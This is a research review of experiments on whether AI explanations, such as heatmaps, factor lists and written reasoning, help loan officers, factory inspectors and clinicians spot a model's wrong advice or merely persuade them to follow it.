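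Participants could also pay a small sum to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation when their pay depended on repayment. On average, they took away 13.3% of that person's earnings, and the penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the rating.

A second experiment removed fairness from the decision. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI labelled high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the label was now probably wrong if it was based on the gap, but still a valid warning if it was based on something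 else. Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan took them through this reasoning step by step, the amount rose by 23.7%.

The evaluator whose letter from the phone company showed that a late payment was a billing error is in the same position. They have the most to gain from reading the model's explanation because they have information the model lacks. Chan's participants tended to overlook this advantage.

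The participants were not working loan officers, however. The registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), planned for 2,500 participants from Prolific in the main experiment. A loan officer may have a much larger bonus at stake but could also lose their job if an audit finds discrimination, so officers might avoid explanations either more or less than the participants did. Bank software may also show the reasons automatically. An officer who preferred not to know could then just not read them, which the bank would find harder to detect than a refusal to click.

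### The cost of checking

Ignoring an explanation can also be a sensible use of time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits. On this view, an explanation helps people catch errors when it makes checking the advice less work than doing the task again.

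Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the loan model's recommendations is wrong, and an evaluator considers it worth 30 minutes of effort to catch a wrong one. A check that always finds the error is then worth 3 minutes per file. If assessing a file from scratch takes 15 minutes, the evaluator will accept the recommendation without checking it. An explanation that reveals every error in 2 minutes makes checking worthwhile. But if it reveals only half of the errors, the check is worth 1.5 minutes, and the evaluator will skip it. The evaluator would also skip the 2-minute check if the model improved so that only one recommendation in 50 was wrong, because even a perfect check would then be worth just 36 seconds.

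Many explanations do little to make the advice easier to check. A bar chart can show that poor grades raised a student's predicted risk of dropping out, but the reader still has to weigh the whole record to decide whether the prediction is right, and reading the chart takes extra time.

The effort of checking the AI's advice also depends on what the person can recognise unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Someone who can identify a bird can see from the picture that the AI has named the wrong one, but there is no similarly quick way to check whether a review is fake.

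### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

Inspecting electronics for defects has more in common with the bird-picture task. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker inspected 200 images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. A component was missing, wrong or faulty on 28 of the boards. Every worker saw a faultless board for reference and a quality score from the AI. Half of the experiment tested the score alone, and the other half added a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect.

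The researchers then repeated the comparison online with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table shows both experiments. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good images passed and the share of bad ones caught, so it gives the rare defects as much weight as the many faultless boards.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
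|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heatmap led factory workers to follow more of the AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice, without spending longer on each image. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% outperformed the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

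The heatmap suits this task because finding a defect on a board full of tiny parts takes much longer than confirming one. A worker can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the reference image and see whether the component is there. They should also be able to see if the AI has reacted to dust or a change in the light. The check doesn't require much expertise, which fits the researchers' finding that the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points among untrained people online, nearly as much as the 7.7 points among factory workers.

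Still, catching the AI's errors accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 images. From the rates in the table, a typical worker made about 187 right decisions with the score alone and 197 with the heatmap. Roughly ten of the extra right decisions came from no longer overriding correct advice, and only about half a decision came from rejecting more wrong advice. Always following the AI would have given 195 right decisions, but workers would have accepted all its mistakes. The heatmap let them follow the AI much more often without also doing that.

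The radiologists did not manage this. They too followed more of the right advice with a heatmap, but they also followed more of the wrong advice, which looks more like persuasion. They found the same share of lesions as before. Their gain came entirely from healthy patients, whose X-rays they correctly cleared about 77% of the time instead of 68%. (The AI was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so the increase in wrong advice followed is uncertain.)

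A likely reason for the difference is that a heatmap leaves more work for the radiologist. It points to a patch of lung, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the faint shadow there is a lesion, and has no picture of the same lung without one. If the AI misses a lesion, the heatmap may draw attention to the wrong place. In both experiments, 14% of the images contained defects or lesions, which is more than the participants would normally see. Staff who rarely encounter a defect may check each marked spot less carefully.

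### Which staff respond

Staff at the same company may also react differently to the same explanation. In *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?*, Carter and Hersh worked with a large bank whose AI predicted whether a loan's final disbursement would be late. They surveyed 685 analysts and managers before and after showing them the predictions. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations, including charts of which factors mattered most overall and a breakdown of how each factor affected the prediction for each loan.

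Senior employees and people who described themselves as AI novices were much less likely to trust the predictions at first. Those who saw explanations were five to seven times as likely to trust the predictions as similar colleagues who saw none. Trust across the whole staff rose by only 4.5%, which suggests that the explanations made little difference to people who already knew AI well.

Carter and Hersh take this as a sign that explanations can narrow the gap between staff with and without AI skills. But they measured trust and did not test whether the newly trusting managers could tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people with no AI experience were also the easiest to persuade with a written explanation, and they accepted wrong suggestions almost as readily as right ones.

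## Credit: whether explanations help loan evaluators catch the model's errors

Carter and Hersh measured whether bank staff trusted a model's predictions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) could also observe whether borrowers repaid. They ran a two-stage field experiment with loan evaluators at a large microloan company in China, varying how much information the evaluators had about each applicant, whether they worked with an AI model, and whether the model's output came with an explanation.

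The smaller set had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership, payment history at other microlenders and the size of the loan relative to income. The larger set added about 60 more, many of which loan officers rarely see. According to *Better together*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business in Arizona, where Lu teaches, the added items included alcohol and tobacco purchases, spending on online gaming cards, phone use, and how often a person went to places such as malls, cinemas and hospitals. An earlier microloan experiment by Lu, Zhang and Li found that unconventional data of this kind can make predictions of default significantly more accurate.

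### Default rates

The school reports these default rates:

| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | not stated | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | about 70 items | 10.6% |
| Model alone | about 70 items | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the model and its explanations | about 70 items | 3.1% |

(The school puts the improvement from the second row to the last at 7.3%, but the difference is 7.5 percentage points, so at least one of its numbers is slightly off.)

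Most of that improvement reflects the model's recommendations, which the evaluators in the last row also had, rather than the explanations. The model alone had a default rate of 5.2%. The further drop of 2.1 percentage points, about 40% of the model's defaults, is a better measure of what the evaluators added. Lu and Zhang's design gives some reason to credit the explanations with this drop, because evaluators with the larger set of information improved on the model only when they also had explanations. Evaluators who had explanations but only 12 items of information did not improve on it.

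However, the school does not report approval rates, and the evaluators could have lowered the default rate just by being stricter. For example, if the company made 1,000 loans on the model's advice, 52 would default. If evaluators turned away 200 of these borrowers, including 27 who would have defaulted, 25 of the remaining 800 would default, or 3.1%. The company would have avoided 27 bad loans but lost 173 good ones, and it might have done as well by refusing the 200 borrowers the model rated riskiest. To rule out strictness as the explanation, the researchers would need to compare evaluators with the model at the same number of approvals.

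### Better-aimed overrides

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) offers some evidence that evaluators do more than become stricter. In a field experiment, evaluators made a decision on a loan application, saw the model's recommendation and then made a final decision. They had either limited or rich information, and the recommendation came with or without the model's rationale. Lu explains on his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, that the study counted both correct approvals and correct refusals. By this measure, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the model alone. Showing the rationale increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had limited information.

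In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the rationale did not substantially change how often evaluators disagreed with the model, but made their overrides more selective and effective. If the rationale had only persuaded evaluators to trust the model more, they would have disagreed with it less often. He also said that evaluators working with the model wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, and that overall approval standards did not shift. He did not explain how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid.

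The best guide to a useful override was what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction. Lu describes this as a rationale whose highlighted factors seem inconsistent with each other or with the case. Two invented applicants at the bank in the earlier example, with its average risk of 10% and its limit of 15%, can illustrate the idea. The model gives both of them a default risk of 20%:

- **Applicant A:** existing debts add 14 points and late-night phone use adds 7, while a high income takes off 6 and home ownership takes off 5.
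- **Applicant B:** existing debts add 4 points, a recent late payment adds 3, a short employment history adds 2 and a low income adds 1.

An evaluator who saw only the scores would have no reason to treat these applicants differently. An evaluator who also sees the reasons can tell that the model recommends refusing A even though it counts two important facts in A's favour. The refusal also depends on late-night phone use. If that turns out to be irrelevant, A's risk drops to 13% and the bank should grant the loan. Discounting any single reason would not bring B's score under the limit.

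Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed with the model more often when it gave contradictory reasons, and were more likely to be right when they did. But the researchers did not assign contradictory reasons to applications at random. The applications that received them may be harder ones, on which the model makes more mistakes. Overrides would then be correct more often even if evaluators had no particular skill at spotting errors. A warning that the model's prediction was uncertain might have led evaluators to question the same applications.

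Evaluators also disagreed with the model more when they differed from it in how they made decisions, but the results did not improve. For example, an evaluator who always gives home ownership more weight than the model does will often override the model, but not especially when it is wrong.

Lu also reported that too much disagreement with the model made decisions worse. An accurate model makes few errors for evaluators to correct. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files with 50 wrong recommendations, an evaluator might override the model on the 40 most suspicious files and be right about 28, for a net gain of 16 correct decisions. If they then overrode another 60 and were right about only 15, those overrides would reduce the number of correct decisions by 30, leaving the evaluator with 14 fewer than the model alone.

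ASU News reports that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. But the four conditions varied information and whether evaluators saw the rationale, not encouragement, so the experiment does not support telling staff to be more sceptical in general.

### One experiment or two

These papers should probably not count as two independent results. Lu and Zhang co-wrote both, and the papers vary the same two factors and acknowledge the same research grant. This overlap makes it likely that the data come from the same experiment. Wang and colleagues cite Lu and Zhang's paper, but neither abstract states whether the data are shared. Even if the data are separate, the same researchers made many of the same choices, and no unconnected team has reproduced the result.

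Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the model only when they had both rich information and explanations, whereas the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes gains in all four of Wang and colleagues' conditions. The choice of outcome measure could explain the difference. An evaluator who overturns the mistaken refusal of a good applicant makes one more correct decision but hardly changes the default rate.

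However, that explanation makes the large fall in defaults harder to understand. If evaluators mainly rescued good applicants from rejection and the number of bad loans stayed the same, the company would have had to make about two-thirds more loans to lower the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1%. Lu's statement that approval standards did not shift seems to rule out such an increase. Either the evaluators also caught a good number of bad borrowers, or the two papers compare different groups. The finding that reasons help when evaluators have plenty to check them against is therefore more credible than the exact size of the fall.

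### Possible mechanisms

Lu and Zhang based their design on psychological theories that distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They expected a large amount of information to make the task challenging enough for evaluators to think carefully, and they expected the explained model to serve as a kind of role model. They conclude that the combination led to "active rethinking", in which evaluators connected a feature highlighted in the explanation with one they had overlooked, and the overlooked feature sometimes revealed the model's mistake.

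Applicant A's late-night phone use could work this way. The evaluator wonders why the applicant is on the phone at three in the morning, checks the location data and finds that the applicant spends most nights at a hospital. With a steady income as well, the applicant looks like a nurse on night shifts, and the phone use is no longer a concern. An evaluator with only 12 items would not have the location data, and one with 70 items but no explanation would have little reason to connect it to the phone use. If this is what happened, it explains why neither the extra information nor the explanations helped alone.

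The explanation may help simply by directing evaluators' attention, even if it doesn't make them think more deeply. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers treat conspicuous financial facts as red flags that show them where to gather more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. Seventy items are too many to examine closely, and a short list of reasons narrows the search. Researchers could test this by highlighting the same items without revealing how they affected the score. If evaluators did equally well, the benefit would come from directing their attention, and a bank could get it without accurately explaining the model's reasoning.

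Staff may also work differently because they expect someone to compare their judgement with the model's. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, separated this effect from the effect of the information in the score at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to small businesses averaged less than $1,300. Applications are decided at each branch by a committee that includes the loan officer who visited the applicant. When the committee can't decide, it passes the file to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, both of which take more staff time.

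The bank had developed a score that estimated default risk from facts already in the application file. The researchers randomly divided applications into three groups. In one, committees saw the score from the start. In another, they had to make an interim decision without the score, knowing that it would appear immediately afterwards. The control group had no score. Committees that had the score from the start spent more time on applications, especially difficult ones, and reached a decision more often. The loans they approved were no more or less likely to default than those in the control group.

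Committees that had to wait for the score also reached more decisions, and 75% of the increase came before they saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar attribute this to the loan officer, who knows things about the applicant that the rest of the committee doesn't and may be too cautious or may favour the borrower. An officer who knows a score is coming has a harder time hiding a weak case.

Loan evaluators might similarly prepare a better argument if they know the model's reasons will appear next to their own decision. Wang and colleagues' procedure makes it possible to check this, because evaluators made a first decision before they saw any advice. If those first decisions were already better in the groups that expected a rationale, the content of the rationale could not have caused the difference.

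### Gender gaps

Explanations also reduced gender bias in lending. The model relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, so its decisions were biased when it worked alone. Lu and Zhang found that this bias shrank when evaluators had both rich information and explanations. An evaluator who sees gaming near the top of the list of factors can consider whether it has much to do with repayment for that applicant. Defaults at the microloan company also fell, whereas Chan's participants gave up the more profitable choice when they rejected biased advice.

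Part of the change could have come from the evaluators' preferences. On the same research page, Lu summarises a study with Hu, Huang and Li, which found that human evaluators of microloans favoured women, partly from preference and partly because of their beliefs about who would repay. These biases would narrow the gap if the gaming data put women at a disadvantage, and widen it if the data put men at a disadvantage, whether or not evaluators had thought carefully about gaming. The study also estimated that removing either bias would increase the lender's profit, so favouring women probably did not cause the fall in defaults. It could still have narrowed the gap, because the overrides that did so may not be the ones that prevented defaults.

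### What loan officers know that the model does not

In the microloan experiments, the applicant's data could contain everything an evaluator needed to correct the model. Many lenders also know things about their customers that aren't in any database, and may be able to improve on a model without an explanation of its score.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All of them used Credit2B, a platform whose advisory board included Costello. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider that started at the model's recommendation, and told them to adjust it using their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation.

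Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit between customers without lending more overall, and their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. The slider detectably reduced credit risk only among private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The model probably already had most of the useful information about public companies and about private firms on social media.

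When suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led them to take on worse credit risks, but it also brought them more future orders. These overrides may have been good business, even though they look harmful if only late payments are counted. The model predicted only payment, while the suppliers also cared about sales. Explaining the credit score would not resolve this difference, because a supplier could agree with the model's estimate of the risk and still want the sale.

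Explanations could still help people recognise when their private information matters. The special issue's introduction describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which participants tended to give the model's forecast the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the model lacked. Telling them which inputs the model used reduced this mistake. For instance, a supplier who learns that a model uses only past payments can tell that news of a customer's large new contract is worth adding.

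*Second Opinions* also studies human review without testing explanations, at the US lender LendingClub. The company randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which gives staff a chance to review the algorithm's decision. Selected borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical observable credit profiles. Reviewers' changes also helped predict defaults beyond the AI's own prediction, which suggests that the reviewers had found real risks the model had missed.

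More contact with borrowers does not always improve decisions. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Its AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to grant a loan, along with the amount, interest rate and term. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, makes the final decision and records the reasons. The AI had decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender brought officers back after regulators capped interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers.

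For loans that the company approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. Officers added to profit on average, but the difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the loan amount. The table converts the results into percentage points of the loan amount.

| Influence on the officer | How the researchers detected it | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
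|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Longer notes, or notes on business prospects, family support, referrals, lawsuits or odd cash flows | +0.2 to +0.5 points |
| Conflicts of interest and weak supervision | Same home town as the borrower, a remote colleague handling the application, or fewer approvals than other officers | −0.6 to −1.0 points |
| Algorithm aversion and fatigue | Complex cases, requests for data the AI had already processed, peak hours, or days around holidays | −0.2 to −1.4 points |

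An explanation might reduce some of these losses. An officer who can see that the AI has already taken a borrower's other loans into account has less reason to ask about them again. But an explanation would do little for an officer who is tired or wants to approve a loan for someone from their home town, because that officer already has a motive to ignore it.

The profit estimates depend on strong assumptions. The slide deck *The value of Man in AI and Man* assumes that a borrower's risk of default is similar under the officer's terms and the AI's, and that people borrow more when their limit is higher. Most of the difference in profit comes from loan size, so an officer who doubles a loan appears to have outperformed the AI if the borrower repays, even if the larger loan was reckless. The sample also leaves out everyone the officers refused, so it cannot show whether they turned away good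 customers.

A trial would be more informative if it recorded refusals as well as repayments. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered experiment scheduled to run from September 2025 to September 2026, was designed to measure both the approval rate and the performance of approved loans. Loan officers whose staff number ends in an odd digit get an AI assistant, but the experiment does not test explanations separately.

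Lenders can also limit harmful overrides by changing who makes the initial decision. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese company that lends against cars. The company first gave officers an algorithm's score as advice, and later let the algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it. After that change, officers made only modest adjustments. Local and non-local borrowers received more similar loans relative to the value of their cars, and the gap in their default rates did not grow.

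The Zhejiang lender changed its officers' incentives instead. From July 2024, it explicitly judged them on the quality of the loans they approved, including defaults, as well as the number. Soft information then added more to profit, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But the losses linked to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew, and Chen and colleagues suggest the new policy may have unintentionally worsened both.

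## Clinicians in experiments: whether explanations expose wrong advice

Researchers can't knowingly give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so they usually test explanations on written cases and old scans. This lets them choose which advice will be wrong and see whether an explanation leads clinicians to reject it. These experiments measure clinicians' decisions, not patients' health. To find out whether patients do better, researchers have to study tools in live use, such as the sepsis alerts that some hospitals have deployed.

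### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 US states. The participants read nine vignettes, short case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, which means that their lungs had suddenly stopped working properly. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient safety site, the clinicians had to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

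Two vignettes came without AI advice, to establish a baseline. Six came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of these six and from deliberately biased models in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. The table shows how often the clinicians' diagnoses were correct, with the change from the baseline in percentage points.

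| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Biased advice without heatmaps lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, about four times as much as standard advice had raised it. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance, since the true effect could be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2.

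The heatmaps did mark the features that the biased models relied on. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its rating was poor evidence about this patient's lungs. The heatmap helps only with the first step. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A clinician who isn't already looking for a biased model would learn very little from colour over a rib.

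Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often its advice is biased. On these figures, AI advice without heatmaps would improve average accuracy if fewer than about one in five cases received biased advice. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one in three. Part of that difference comes from clinicians making better use of sound advice when they had heatmaps, and much of it could be due to chance.

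### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

Heatmaps might work better for specialists who know exactly what to look for. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 neurosurgeons and neurosurgical trainees in Canada. Each looked at up to 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a heatmap.

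The clinicians' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The heatmap's gain of 0.8 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI alone was right 88.0% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also published the number of decisions of each kind, which makes it possible to separate right advice from wrong:

| Doctor's answer matched the AI's | Before seeing any advice | After the AI's answer | After the heatmap |
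|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 (86.0%) | 612 (91.3%) | 616 (91.9%) |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 39 (43.8%) | 47 (52.8%) | 46 (51.7%) |

The AI's answer swayed doctors toward both right and wrong decisions, but they did better overall because it was usually right. After then seeing the heatmap, they revised only 13 of 759 decisions, nine of them correctly.

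The heatmaps' failure is unlikely to be due to poor faithfulness, because the researchers had compared 16 methods of producing them and picked the one that best reflected how the model reached its decisions. They attribute the failure to the format, which gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. A bright area over a tumour confirms that the model found the tumour, but it doesn't show why the model chose one grade over the other, since a tumour of either grade would be highlighted. Doctors also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. One heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction averaged 4.1, so a doctor who trusted the more plausible heatmap could end up trusting the wrong prediction.

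The procedure may have limited the heatmap's influence, because doctors saw it immediately after they had considered the AI's answer and committed to their own. They might pay more attention to the heatmap if they saw it together with the AI's answer. However, Jabbour and colleagues' participants did not have to commit to an answer between seeing the AI's rating and seeing the heatmap, and they still missed the bias.

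### Prescribing and faulty explanations

Treatment decisions are harder to study because experts often disagree about the right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a simple list of the factors that had mattered most.

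The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, and the suggestion with the list of factors shifted them by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the list. The explanation therefore did not make the advice more persuasive. The experiment can't show whether the doctors prescribed better, because sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose.

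Several doctors said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this creates a dilemma for designers. An AI may be valuable because it detects patterns that doctors don't recognise, but an explanation based on such a pattern will seem odd to doctors, and they will have no way to tell whether the pattern is real or the AI has made a mistake.

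He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had specialists correct implausible explanations from a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In one case, doctors had cut a patient's insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added rules based on clinical guidelines, the revised explanation listed it as a reason for a higher dose. Across 40 cases, the share of listed reasons that experts considered fully correct rose from roughly half to three-quarters.

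However, the rules changed the explanations but not the model that chose the dose. If the model had misread the rise in blood sugar, the revised explanation would hide an error that the original would have exposed. Making an explanation agree better with medical knowledge can therefore make it less useful for catching errors.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, and three specialists supplied the reference doses. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the recommended dose and the explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The four junior clinicians improved significantly with the full system compared with no AI, while the four senior ones barely changed. All eight went through the three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, with the same cases each time,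 so practice may account for part of the improvement.

In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanation with a faulty one without warning the clinicians. They shuffled the reasons and their effects, so that a high blood sugar reading might appear as grounds for less insulin, and had experts confirm that the result was medically unreasonable. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful, especially for junior doctors.

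So the clinicians responded to the content of the explanations and were not simply reassured by having one. But the researchers did not change the recommended doses, so this is a different test from Jabbour and colleagues'. A clinician who rejected a good dose because the explanation was nonsensical would be making a harmful override. The researchers' measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline may reflect reasonable doubt about a strange explanation. The experiment shows that bad explanations can reduce the benefit of good advice, but not whether good explanations help clinicians reject a bad dose.

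### Something to check

In the Siemens factory, workers with heatmaps could compare a marked spot on a circuit board with the same spot on a faultless one, and they rejected more of the AI's mistakes. Clinicians can rarely make such a direct comparison with medical images, but some explanations come closer to allowing one than others.

In 2022, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with the box and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% correctly with the box and 26.1% with the comparison image, a difference that could easily be chance.

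Physicians shown the box also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The box may have encouraged them to see the finding the AI had named. The comparison image showed only the diagnosis the AI had suggested, so physicians who doubted the advice had no images of other diagnoses to compare. Every participant saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment couldn't test whether either was better than no explanation.

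Other kinds of explanation may be easier to check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several of them, similar past cases or named clinical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the tool. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved only the opinions. A radiologist can check a named concept such as "irregular border" against the image, but a patch of colour gives them no specific claim to check. The researchers warn that the evidence is fragile, and they treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

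Even an explanation that clinicians can check may cover only part of the model's reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who had used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and spot errors there, but it was of little use for judging how the model had combined the lesions into an overall stage.

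A written explanation can in principle cover every step of the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three got advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one group saw only a diagnosis, one saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis.

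The data on wrong advice don't strongly support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed the top suggestion 80.0% of the time, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks as if someone has already weighed them.

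GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%), so part of the improvement came from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, and the difference was no longer significant.

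### Differences between individual clinicians

Clinicians differ widely in how they use the same advice, which averages can hide. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, before and after seeing an AI's rating. The AI was wrong about five of the lesions. It gave no explanations, so the results show how much dermatologists differ without them.

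Dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. The largest individual gain was four more correct answers out of 24, and the largest loss was two. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 10.0% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer in 14.4% of cases where they were right and it was wrong.

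That looks like the reverse of selective reliance, but the scoring exaggerates it because Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who had correctly rated a benign mole at 10 out of 100 lost credit by moving to 41, whereas one who had wrongly rated it at 90 had to move down to 40 to gain credit. Measured by how far they moved along the scale, participants gave slightly more weight to correct advice than to wrong advice.

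Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, both when it corrected their mistakes and when it was wrong. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less and were less likely to follow it in either case. Trust and experience therefore affected how much dermatologists relied on the AI, but not how well they chose when to rely on it. Accuracy rose by about one point both for those with up to five years of experience and for those with more.

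Clinicians also differ in whether they want an explanation. Jin and colleagues asked the 35 neurosurgeons before each heatmap whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, including five who never did. Seven said yes for more than 70%, including three who always did. The neurosurgeons asked for heatmaps more often when the AI disagreed with them, which is when an explanation is most likely to change a decision.

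A manager can't easily predict which doctors will respond to explanations. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, how closely doctors followed the explained doses was not linked to their attitude to AI or to how useful they said the explanations were. Years of experience also made little or no difference. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians with the same information about a simulated patient prescribed widely varying doses before they saw the AI's recommendation, and changed 46% of their prescriptions afterward. Those whose first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

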